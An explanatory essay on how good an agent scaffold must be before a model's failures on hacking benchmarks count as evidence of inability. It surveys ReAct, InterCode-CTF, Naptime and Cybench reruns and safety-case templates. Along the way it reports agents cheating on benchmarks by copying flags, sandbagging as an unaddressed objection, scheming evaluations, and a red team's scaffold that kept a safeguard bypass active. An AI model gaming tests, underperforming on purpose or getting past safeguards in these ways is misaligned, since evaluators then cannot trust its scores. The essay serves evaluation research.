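# How good an agent scaffold must be before a model's failures count as inability

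## Inability claims and the scaffold around the model

An inability claim is a claim that an AI model cannot do a specified dangerous task, offered as a reason to treat the model as safe. Developers of large language models make such claims when they release a new model. The usual evidence is that the model failed a set of tests, such as hacking exercises. But a language model on its own only reads and writes text. To attempt a hacking exercise, it needs a program around it that passes it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. This program is called a scaffold, or a harness in many sources, and a poor one can make a capable model fail. Anyone who treats failures as evidence of inability therefore has to show that the scaffold was good enough, and to specify whose scaffolds it is being compared with.

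### How a scaffold works

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simple and influential scaffold that runs in a loop. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning about what to do next, and then an action, which is a command in a fixed format. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the text the model reads on its next turn.

One of the examples they wrote by hand to show the model the format is a question about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The model has to find the elevation of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. The scaffold offers three actions on Wikipedia: "search" returns the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and "finish" submits an answer. The first thought is a plan to find the article, then the area,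 then its elevation. The model searches for the orogeny and gets the article's opening passage. The second thought is that this passage doesn't mention the eastern sector, so the model uses a lookup, which returns a sentence naming the High Plains. A search for the High Plains returns a page that lists two meanings of the name. The next thought is to choose the American region. A new search shows that the land there rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the model submits that range as its answer.

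In the paper's notation, the agent at step *t* has a context *c*ₜ, which contains all earlier actions and every observation so far, and it picks an action *a*ₜ from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is an action chosen from *L*. It doesn't affect the outside world and only adds to the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

This small addition greatly improved results on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The team ran Google's PaLM-540B through 134 games. It won 71% of them with the best prompt whose worked examples included thoughts, and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. The six prompts with thoughts differed only in which worked examples they contained, yet their success rates ranged from 48% to 71%.

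The team also read 50 failed runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. In 23% of these failures, the search returned nothing useful, and the researchers had deliberately made the search tool weaker than the best retrieval software of the time. In another 29%, the answer was right but worded differently from the answer key. About half of the 50 runs were therefore weak evidence of what PaLM could not do.

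Later scaffolds keep the loop and give the model more tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Because a model can read only so much text at once, they also add memory by saving notes to files or condensing the older parts of a long run (called compaction). Some have the model write a plan first and check off its parts. Some retry a failed command, or restart from a saved state. Some start subagents, copies of the model that each work on one piece of the job and report back.

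OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated computer networks when the scaffold used compaction. An evaluator who left compaction out would therefore have understated what the model could do.

### What a test measures

Much of the evidence about models' hacking ability comes from capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the solver must find a secret string, the flag, somewhere in the target system. A computer can grade each run by checking whether the solver found the flag. Published scores on InterCode-CTF, a public collection of these tasks, were low, but better agents later scored higher.

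The evaluator gives each run a budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), attempts, time and money. Scores depend heavily on this budget. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on a simulated network by up to 59%. The score was still rising at the highest budget the institute tried.

Success at *k* attempts, written @*k*, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* independent tries. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a 5% chance on one try becomes a 40% chance over ten. The right *k* depends on the harm. Someone working on a stolen file at home can fail many times, while an intruder in a closely watched network may get only one chance.

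Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best possible performance. Evaluators may improve the prompts, tools or scaffold, allow more compute, or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). Under-elicitation occurs when the setup holds a model's test result below what it could achieve.

### From failures to inability

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a developer can make for a model's safety into four kinds. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument relies on monitoring and other restrictions, a trustworthiness argument on the model's good behaviour, and a deference argument on the judgement of credible AI advisers. They expected developers to start with inability arguments and move down the list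 as models became more capable.

Stripped down, an inability argument from test failures runs like this:

1. Model *M* failed tasks *T* in scaffold *S* with budget *B*.
2. *S* and *B* are at least as good as what the relevant actor will have.
3. *T* is no harder than the harmful task.
4. So that actor cannot do the harm with *M*.

The relevant actor is usually a person or group who would misuse the model to cause the harm in question. Evaluators describe such an actor by their skill, time and money.

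Let *p*(*S*, *B*) be the share of the tasks in *T* that *M* solves in scaffold *S* with budget *B*. A test alone shows only that *M* can score at least *p*(*S*, *B*), and *M* might score higher in a better scaffold. The premise about the scaffold supplies an upper bound. If *S* and *B* are at least as good as every scaffold *S*′ and budget *B*′ open to the actor, then *p*(*S*′, *B*′) ≤ *p*(*S*, *B*), so the actor can get at most the measured score from *M* on those tasks. For an actor with a better scaffold or a larger budget, the score is still only a lower bound.

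The scaffold has to be "at least as good" for this model and this kind of work. A scaffold that tops a general coding leaderboard may work poorly for breaking into networks. The comparison of tasks can also be wrong. If *T* requires a skill that the harm does not, a model may fail *T* and still be able to cause the harm.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on the model's score, in deployment, on some measure of risk. The bound holds only if the evaluator's red team (the people who play the attacker) is at least as capable as the real adversary. The essay mostly compares the two on labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers and outclasses lone-wolf terrorists. It does not outclass the whole open-source community, but it can read the same published methods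 as the terrorists.

That reasoning applies only at a fixed point in time. As public scaffolds improve, the evaluator has to rerun the tests, and the developer has to be able to act on a bad result. According to Redwood Research, this depends on the model staying secure on the developer's own servers. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot take them back.

Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to find the best possible scaffold for any given task, but they think it must argue that it is "sufficiently competitive" with bad actors. It might do so by arguing that future gains from scaffolds will be too small to make the model dangerous, or that someone will track those gains and reassess. The second argument is safer, because the results on ALFWorld and on token budgets make it hard to assume that the gains will be small.

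### Where the failures enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one based on inability. It divides the claim that a model is too weak to cause serious harm into several capability red lines, then offers evidence that the model has not crossed them.

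*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to hacking. Its top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It breaks this claim into risk models, each combining an actor, a method of attack and a target. In its running example, the actor is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The harm is that the model makes this person as good as someone with one to three years of security experience at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

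Nobody can test that directly, so the template substitutes proxy tasks, concrete tasks whose results track the real ability. Here, the proxies are two suites of CTFs, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The evaluators base the thresholds on how people at each skill level score without the model's help. The results follow, along with a separate claim that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model.

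The scaffold matters to the case because of that side claim. Goemans and colleagues define ordinary ("prosaic") under-elicitation as effort that falls short of what the actor in the risk model could foreseeably manage. Evaluators therefore need to do more work when the actor is more capable. Limited effort may be enough for the data analyst. In the most demanding cases, evaluators add tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and keep revising them until further work improves results little and they no longer see spurious failures, which come from easily fixed faults in the setup or the model's habits.

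The template acknowledges two weaknesses in this scheme, both involving improvements that evaluators cannot see. People who build a better scaffold may keep it private, and a state may hold private data on software vulnerabilities that makes its fine-tuning better than anyone else's. For both, the template proposes a threshold conservative enough that a modest real-world gain would not make the model dangerous. This helps if someone can roughly estimate how large the hidden gain could be.

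Under the template, developers should test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a great worry elsewhere. This holds if the scaffold stays the same as the harm gets harder to cause. But the template's list of actors extends to states that spend between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation and build specialised scaffolds for it. Failures in a setup suited to an attacker with $1,000 do not show that the model would also fail in a state's scaffold.

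The template is hypothetical, but Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, present a case with results for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 models and some competing models of the same period. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers do not endorse. The argument is indirect, meaning that it aims to show the model lacks a skill that scheming requires. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes this type of argument from tests of the dangerous act itself. According to Phuong and colleagues, severe harm from scheming would require both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of the model's own situation. They wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and they count the case as valid as long as a model passes less than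 80% of at least one set. The best models passed two of the stealth tests and three of the situational awareness tests.

In this case the actor is the model itself, and the scaffold that matters is the one in which the company will run it. This matters in the situational awareness tests, where the model works as an agent on a Linux computer and has to discover that a setting, such as a disabled tool, is blocking it, and then change that setting. Agents succeeded far more often when the researchers told them about the relevant settings. Phuong and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models lacked awareness but could act on the information once they had it. A scaffold whose prompts or stored notes contain the same information would therefore make up for what the models lacked in the test.

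In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that they could not tell whether the "AI model" in DeepMind's published case meant the language model alone or the model with its scaffold, memory and tools. They judged that the results moderately supported claims about the test tasks but only weakly supported claims about deployment. Their complaint that the tests covered only the model's core is a little harsh, since the agents did have standard tools. But the mismatch they describe is real, because the case does not describe the scaffold in which Google's staff would run the model.

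The way the team scored repeated attempts and tuned its prompts raises smaller doubts. A model passes a situational awareness test if it succeeds in more than 20% of 50 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed a test that required an agent to recover information from its own logs, because it succeeded in only 18% of runs. At that rate, five independent tries would produce at least one success about 63% of the time. The team tuned its prompts only for the Gemini models and reused them for the others, and it says it has less confidence in the other models' results.

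A scaffold that matches the actor's is necessary for an inability claim but not sufficient, because failures count as evidence only if the model performed as well as it could. Phuong and colleagues took no measures against sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks the DeepMind case, lists as one open objection that a model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. It finds that many of the objections would defeat an argument from inability alone, and concludes that there is a strong case for dropping the inability branch and relying on control.

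### Three candidates for the standard

The reference standard is the agent that the evaluator's scaffold must at least match before a model's failures count as inability. One candidate is the coding or computer-use agents that the developer offers to users, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Another is the best publicly available agent, whoever built it. The most demanding is the best agent scaffold that the most capable misuse actor under consideration could build or buy.

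Laws and company policies word the standard differently, and one evaluator may use more than one version. OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to run the Codex scaffold at a minimum, whatever else they try. For a claim about what a model can do at its best, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use.

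## Published failures that better agents overturned

In 2023 and 2024, several teams published tests in which language models did badly at hacking. Other researchers then gave models better scaffolds and got much higher scores on the same tests, nearly perfect in two cases. These reruns are the main reason to distrust a claim of inability based on failures in a weak scaffold. But some of them also changed the model, the tasks or the number of attempts, so the published before-and-after figures don't measure the scaffold's effect alone. Reruns from 2025 and 2026 that kept the model fixed had more mixed results.

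### InterCode-CTF, from 40% to 95%

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a hacking practice site for high-school students. The model gets a short problem statement and a Linux command line. The set is part of *InterCode* (2023), a framework for testing models on code they can run and correct. *InterCode* already noted that people and agents can rarely solve a hacking challenge in one go.

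In the first published test, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. In 2024, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind) reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, which readers took as a sign that models were weak hackers. Later that year, EnIGMA, an agent with special interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported a score of 81 out of 85, or 95%. Palisade Research, which produced the paper, blamed the earlier low scores on poor elicitation.

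The Palisade team started from the original scaffold, a basic loop that allowed ten commands per task. The model could see only its last five commands and their outputs, with each output cut to 500 characters. GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks on the first attempt. GPT-4, an older model, solved 40, which suggests that the loop suited GPT-4o badly.

After reading the logs, the team showed the model its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each output, and installed the Linux tools and Python packages that the model had tried to use. It also turned on "structured output", an OpenAI feature that forces replies into a fixed format, so that commands and flags came out valid. It kept these repairs and added ReAct's written thoughts. The last version gave the model 30 turns and had o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, write a plan partway through.

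| Setup with GPT-4o | Attempts | Solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 1 | 26 |
| Basic loop | 10 | 43 |
| ReAct, full history, more tools | 1 | 71 |
| ReAct, full history, more tools | 5 | 76 |
| The same, with a plan by o1-preview and 30 turns | 1 | 76 |
| The same, with a plan by o1-preview and 30 turns | 5 | 81 |

GPT-4o gained 55 tasks between the first row and the last. ReAct and the repairs added 45 of them, with one attempt and no help from another model. The stronger planner and the extra turns added five, and the extra attempts added another five.

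More attempts could not make up for the basic loop. If GPT-4o had a 31% chance of solving each task, it would have solved about 97% of them in ten independent tries. It solved 51%, so it must have kept failing on many of the same tasks. An evaluator who only repeated the original test would have become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The most important repair is harder to identify. Turtayev and colleagues credit ReAct, with some evidence. After the same repairs, Plan&Solve, in which the model plans before acting, solved 56 tasks on one attempt, compared with 71 for ReAct. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of action in parallel, solved 62.

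The team also ran an ablation study, changing one part of the best agent at a time. All figures below are for five attempts.

| Change to the best agent | Solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No added tools or packages | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
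| Original command format instead of structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 |

Most of these drops are small, partly because five attempts can hide the loss of any one part. A difference of two or three tasks could also be luck. The study never tested the agent without the thoughts or the full history, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed to the jump from 26 to 71.

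The two largest drops are more informative. Without structured output, the agent solved eight fewer tasks, and a badly formatted command is a clear example of a spurious failure. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, the agent solved ten fewer. But the small model still solved 71 tasks in the good scaffold, while GPT-4o solved 43 in the basic loop, even with twice as many attempts.

### How far the comparison holds

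DeepMind's 29% and Palisade's 95% come from different models. Palisade used newer OpenAI models and never ran Gemini 1.0, so the results don't show how much better Gemini 1.0 would have done in Palisade's scaffold. Palisade did overturn the wider belief that language models of 2024 could not do such tasks.

The task sets differ too. Palisade dropped 15 tasks: twelve that needed online resources no longer available, two that needed vision, and one with an outdated answer. According to Turtayev and colleagues, DeepMind dropped these and seven more. That would leave 78 tasks, not the 81 DeepMind counted, so the exact overlap is unclear. The difference in task sets has little effect on the result, because even if all 15 dropped tasks count as failures, Palisade still solved 81 of 100, ahead of both EnIGMA and the original test.

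A more serious worry is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test's answers in training. The tasks and many of their solutions are public. Palisade's team grew suspicious when an agent that was stuck on one task went to a website belonging to another and submitted that task's flag. The researchers then told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only a turn or two, and the team thought those tasks might simply be easy, but it concluded that the training data probably contained part of the benchmark. Even if all nine count as failures, at least 72 of the 85 tasks still count as solved. But this check catches only flags that the model can recite, so it would miss a model that remembers the method of a published solution and carries it out.

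Palisade tuned its agent on the same tasks used for the final score. Over several weeks, the team read the logs of failed runs, installed what was missing and ran the tasks again. The 95% is therefore likely to be higher than the same agent would get on new tasks of equal difficulty. Palisade says in its paper that a little engineering may be enough to unlock a model's abilities, but in its project summary it says that proper elicitation took significant effort. Both can be true, since each fix was simple but finding the right ones took time, and an evaluator with a week before a release might not find them.

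Most of these objections don't apply to GPT-4o's rise from 26 to 71 of the 85 tasks, because the model, the tasks and the number of attempts all stayed the same. Memorised answers were available to GPT-4o in both scaffolds, though a better scaffold may have helped it use them. Tuning makes the 71 a weaker guide to performance on new tasks, but GPT-4o was still able to do most of the 59 tasks it had failed in the basic loop, so those failures didn't show inability.

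Two later studies repeat the finding with other models. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) compares two scaffolds with GPT-4-Turbo on all 100 tasks, with one attempt each. The model solved 39 in the original scaffold and 73 in a new one called CTFAgent. Many failures in the original scaffold's logs came from missing Python packages that the model failed to install. CTFAgent supplied better tools and a live connection to remote servers. It also searched a database of techniques drawn from published solutions to past contests, so part of the gain came from outside knowledge, but the model still solved 59 tasks without the database.

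The researchers then entered CTFAgent in picoCTF 2024, a contest held after InterCode-CTF was released. CTFAgent solved 19 challenges, while an older scaffold solved 12, so its advantage extended beyond the benchmark's tasks.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) dealt with the tuning problem more directly in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They split 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for the final test. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model anyone can download, solved 58% of the test tasks on one attempt in an existing scaffold. The researchers then asked how much an attacker could improve this score with eight hours on one H100 data-centre chip, for less than $36. The attacker could not use outside knowledge or a stronger model.

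In the best method, the model read the record of each failed run, revised its own prompt and tried again. This raised the score by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to above 80%, and beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts. However, the method needs a target that the attacker can reset, and the 40% gain compares several attempts with one.

An attacker who gets only one try at a target has to improve the agent beforehand. Wei and colleagues had the model rewrite its own scaffold, using scores on the development tasks as feedback. The model found versions that did better on one attempt, though progress was noisy and took more computing time. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped.

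### Project Naptime and CyberSecEval 2

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, published in 2024, went through a similar reversal a few months before Palisade's paper. Two of its tests ask a model to exploit memory-handling flaws in small C++ programs. In the buffer overflow test, the model must find an input that makes the program print a score it could not normally reach. In the advanced memory corruption test, the input must crash the program. Meta's researchers found that no model did well and concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

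Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers on Google's Project Zero team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. It made the model work in a way that no human researcher does. The model received the whole source file and had to reply with a single string, without writing out any reasoning or running the program to see what its answer did.

They proposed five principles for such tests. The model should have room to reason at length, a program it can interact with, and specialised tools. A computer should be able to check each answer with certainty. The model should also explore different hypotheses in separate runs, because models handled several badly within one run.

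Their scaffold, Naptime, put this into practice by giving the model a tool for navigating source code, a Python interpreter for calculations and building inputs, and a debugger for watching the program run. A fourth tool let the model submit an answer for automatic checking or give up. Each run could last up to 16 steps, and the researchers reported success at 1, 10 and 20 attempts.

They also reran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the extra attempts. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 1:

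| Test | Original prompt @1 | Original prompt @20 | Naptime @1 | Naptime @20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, after removal of an easy solution | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The scaffold clearly caused the difference in scores on buffer overflows. With one attempt each, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in Naptime and 0.02 with the original prompt. Its score with the original prompt was still far below 0.71 when it was given 20 attempts. Meta generated the test programs artificially, so memorised answers are a less likely explanation here than on InterCode-CTF.

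The memory corruption result is weaker than the announced figures suggest. Glazunov and Brand announced a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but 0.24 was the previous top score on the test, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Part of the rise came from AddressSanitizer, a standard tool that reliably catches memory errors. With it, GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled to 0.32 on the original prompt. The researchers then noticed that many of the programs crashed on any unexpected character, which made them far too easy. After they fixed this, GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt was only slightly higher in Naptime (0.32) than with the original prompt (0.26). Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime on one attempt (0.22 against 0.27) but much better over 20 (0.58 against 0.32). The scaffold therefore helped mainly when combined with repeated attempts.

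Naptime also did little for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 on buffer overflows over 20 attempts, up from 0.19 with the original prompt. Glazunov and Brand suspect that smaller models can't reliably chain so many tool calls. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 after they added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. An evaluator who had stopped at 0.26 would have mistaken the effect of incomplete instructions for the model's inability.

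Neither researcher took the result as proof of danger. Both thought models still had to improve substantially before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work, because the hard part of that work is knowing where to look in a large system.

### Later reruns with the model held fixed

Newer benchmarks are harder. NYU CTF Bench has 200 tasks from a university contest, and Cybench has 40 from professional-level contests. CyberGym has 1,507 real vulnerabilities in open-source software, and the agent must write an input that triggers each one. Changing the scaffold has usually moved scores less on these benchmarks than on InterCode-CTF.

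In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran three models on 180 of the NYU tasks in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. D-CIPHER is newer and more elaborate, with a planner that directs other agents. With three attempts per task, EnIGMA did better with every model. The gap was 5 percentage points for GPT-4.1 (19.4% against 14.4%), 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An evaluator therefore can't judge a scaffold by how recent or complex it is.

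The same study shows how a scaffold can raise a score without eliciting more of the model's ability. When Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER, its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, mostly by copying the flag from a website. In one case the agent installed a software package containing the benchmark's answers and printed the flag. Claiming that a better agent has overturned a low score therefore requires checking the logs for cheating first.

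The widest spread between scaffolds on Cybench comes from *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the small company Alias Robotics. The team ran one of the company's own mid-range models in five scaffolds on 33 of the tasks. It solved 15 in Claude Code, 15 in Codex, 10 in a coding agent from Mistral, 10 in a minimal scaffold that the team had tuned on Cybench itself, and 7 in CAI, the company's security scaffold. The same model therefore solved about twice as many tasks in the best scaffolds as in the worst. CAI ran under tighter limits on cost and turns, which may explain some of the gap. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, with one passage reporting 18 solves in Claude Code.

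Four of the scaffolds solved 19 tasks when they ran at the same time and shared notes, compared with 17 when they ran separately. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Scaffolds with similar average scores can also succeed on different tasks. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, two made for general coding and two for hacking contests, and found similar scores in all four. But GPT-4.1 succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks in at least one scaffold, nearly double the best single scaffold's score. Some of that gain comes from having four tries, so the proper comparison would be with four runs of one scaffold. Still, an attacker who wants one particular exploit can try all four, so one scaffold's average score is a poor guide to that attacker's chances.

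Other parts of the setup mattered more than the choice among those four scaffolds. GPT-5 solved 7.7% of a CyberGym subset with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini did poorly partly because it kept stopping to ask for confirmation from a user who wasn't there. Wang and colleagues advise agent builders to handle such behavior.

### Where a better scaffold changed little

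*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor assigns work to subagents, keeps notes and checks findings before submitting them. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold. The team attributed the difference to sampling variance.

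The team then ran the agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines and scored the valid vulnerabilities they found by difficulty and severity. All three agents used GPT-5. ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. Each ran only once, and ARTEMIS's developers also designed the scoring, but the records suggest that running time is a plausible cause of the gap. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS could continue for the full ten hours that counted. In MAPTA, another hacking scaffold, GPT-5 refused the task and found nothing, although it never refused in ARTEMIS.

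A scaffold that adds nothing on short, self-contained puzzles may add a lot on a long operation. If a more elaborate scaffold does no better than a simple one on Cybench, the simple one is good enough for tasks like those in Cybench, but not necessarily for others.

Results from ordinary software work also conflict. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports that the choice among three scaffolds explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But one of the three models scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares four models in a minimal scaffold and in three fuller ones, including Codex. None of the fuller scaffolds raised any model's score, though the sample was only 58 chains of coding requests.

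*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which changing the scaffold greatly changed a model's score. In the most striking cases, switching from SWE-Agent, a coding scaffold, to a general-purpose one lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%.

The small differences in these findings mostly come from comparisons between scaffolds that already suit the task, while the large ones appear where one scaffold has a serious fault or was made for something else. Palisade and Project Zero got large improvements because the setups they replaced were poor. One showed the model little of its own history, and the other did not allow it to reason. A modern evaluator is unlikely to make those mistakes and can expect smaller gains from swapping one competent scaffold for another. But a low score alone doesn't show whether the scaffold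 was competent.

### Where these benchmarks stand now

InterCode-CTF and Cybench are largely no longer useful for distinguishing between the strongest models. *CT0* (2026) reports that the best scores on 33 Cybench tasks rose from under 20% to above 80% in two years. GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the 33, with three attempts per task and up to $40 for each. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of nearly 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated. CyberGym was much harder when it appeared, with a best score of 22.0%. Several developers now report CyberGym results when they release a model.

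Some of the high scores overstate what the agents can do. *Every Model Cheats* warns that most developers count a flag as a success without checking how the model got it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 runs on four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they could trace only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags to an exploit the agent had carried out. In other runs the agent found the flag exposed, remembered it or guessed it. Counting those flags as successes makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so this error would not lead to a false claim of inability.

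Capable models can still easily get low scores. Milner and colleagues ran six of the strongest models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in D-CIPHER with its default settings and a limit of $3 per attempt. The median model recovered 36% of the flags on Cybench. GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the 33 tasks in *CT0*. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 36% is a median across six models and *CT0* leaves out seven tasks that may be harder or broken. But even if GPT-5.5 had failed all seven, it would have solved 68% of the full benchmark. Milner and colleagues were studying how agents find flags and did not claim that the models were incapable. A developer who published the 36% as a measure of what these models could do would have repeated the mistake of 2024.

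In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a coding model and three other open models solved between 17% and 27% of Cybench tasks, with ten attempts per task. The report concludes that these rates "highlight the current limitations of frontier LLMs" on professional-level challenges. Anthropic's score of nearly 100% contradicts that claim about frontier models, but it does not show how many more tasks the four models could solve in a better scaffold. Only a rerun with the same models could show that.

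## Choosing the reference standard for a claim

A scaffold can be good enough for one claim and too weak for another. The claim "this model cannot break into a company's network" covers every scaffold anyone might put around the model. "A data analyst with $1,000 cannot use this model to break into a company's network" covers only the scaffolds the analyst could get. "This model is no better at breaking into networks than the last one" leaves open whether either model can do it. So an evaluator has to settle a claim's wording before choosing the reference standard.

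### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI separates three kinds of claim and recommends a different scaffold for each. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Claim | Example | Recommended scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation | The model can take over a simulated network. | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
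| Controlled comparison | The new model beats the old one at hacking tasks. | One shared scaffold, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget |
| Safeguard robustness | The model's filters stop an expert from getting help with an attack. | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack for a defined adversary |

A scaffold can suit a controlled comparison but be unfit for supporting a claim that a model is unable to do a task. Models in a comparison share a scaffold so that differences in their scores come from the models. OpenAI gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it typically takes a human, that an AI agent has a given chance of completing. It runs the models on the same tasks in a small set of reusable scaffolds, one of them based on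 ReAct. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it retested models in the new setup to keep the results comparable.

A controlled comparison of models *M* and *N* estimates the difference between their scores, *p*ₘ(*S*, *B*) − *p*ₙ(*S*, *B*), for one choice of scaffold *S* and budget *B*. An inability claim about *M* instead requires *p*ₘ(*S*′, *B*′) to stay below a danger threshold for every scaffold *S*′ and budget *B*′ available to the actor. Suppose *S* lacks compaction, and this lowers both models' scores by 30 percentage points. The estimated difference is still correct, but neither score can be used as an upper bound.

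A shared scaffold can also hold back one model more than another. The basic loop on InterCode-CTF suited GPT-4o less well than it suited the older GPT-4. OpenAI accepts that maximum elicitation would ideally use a separate scaffold for each model and task, but considers this impractical for now. That is a fair reason to share a scaffold when comparing twenty models, but not when claiming inability, because an attacker has to tune only one scaffold, for one model and one kind of target.

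Strong elicitation comes closer to what an inability claim needs, but OpenAI words claims of that kind as statements that a model can do something, so a single success can prove them. OpenAI is more cautious about failures and wants the report to call a result a lower bound if the score is still rising when the evaluator stops.

OpenAI's wording for capability claims also refers to "a capable user", and someone trying to misuse a model may do things that no ordinary user would bother with. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its expert red team found a way past them, then used Codex to build a custom scaffold that inserted the same trick into each exchange and preserved it over long runs. OpenAI concludes that safeguard tests should match the adversary. The same reasoning applies to an inability claim about misuse, since someone who can build a scaffold to defeat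 filters can also build one to improve the model's hacking.

Claims about inability and claims about safeguards need separate tests. A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it, so an evaluator should test inability with the refusals removed as far as possible. A developer who then wants to rely on refusals and filters has to defend the claim that those safeguards work.

### Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code of Practice

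The most explicit official standard is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. The chapter concerns only the most advanced models, and its chairs assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

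A developer can show compliance without following the Code, but the obligations behind it are binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls.

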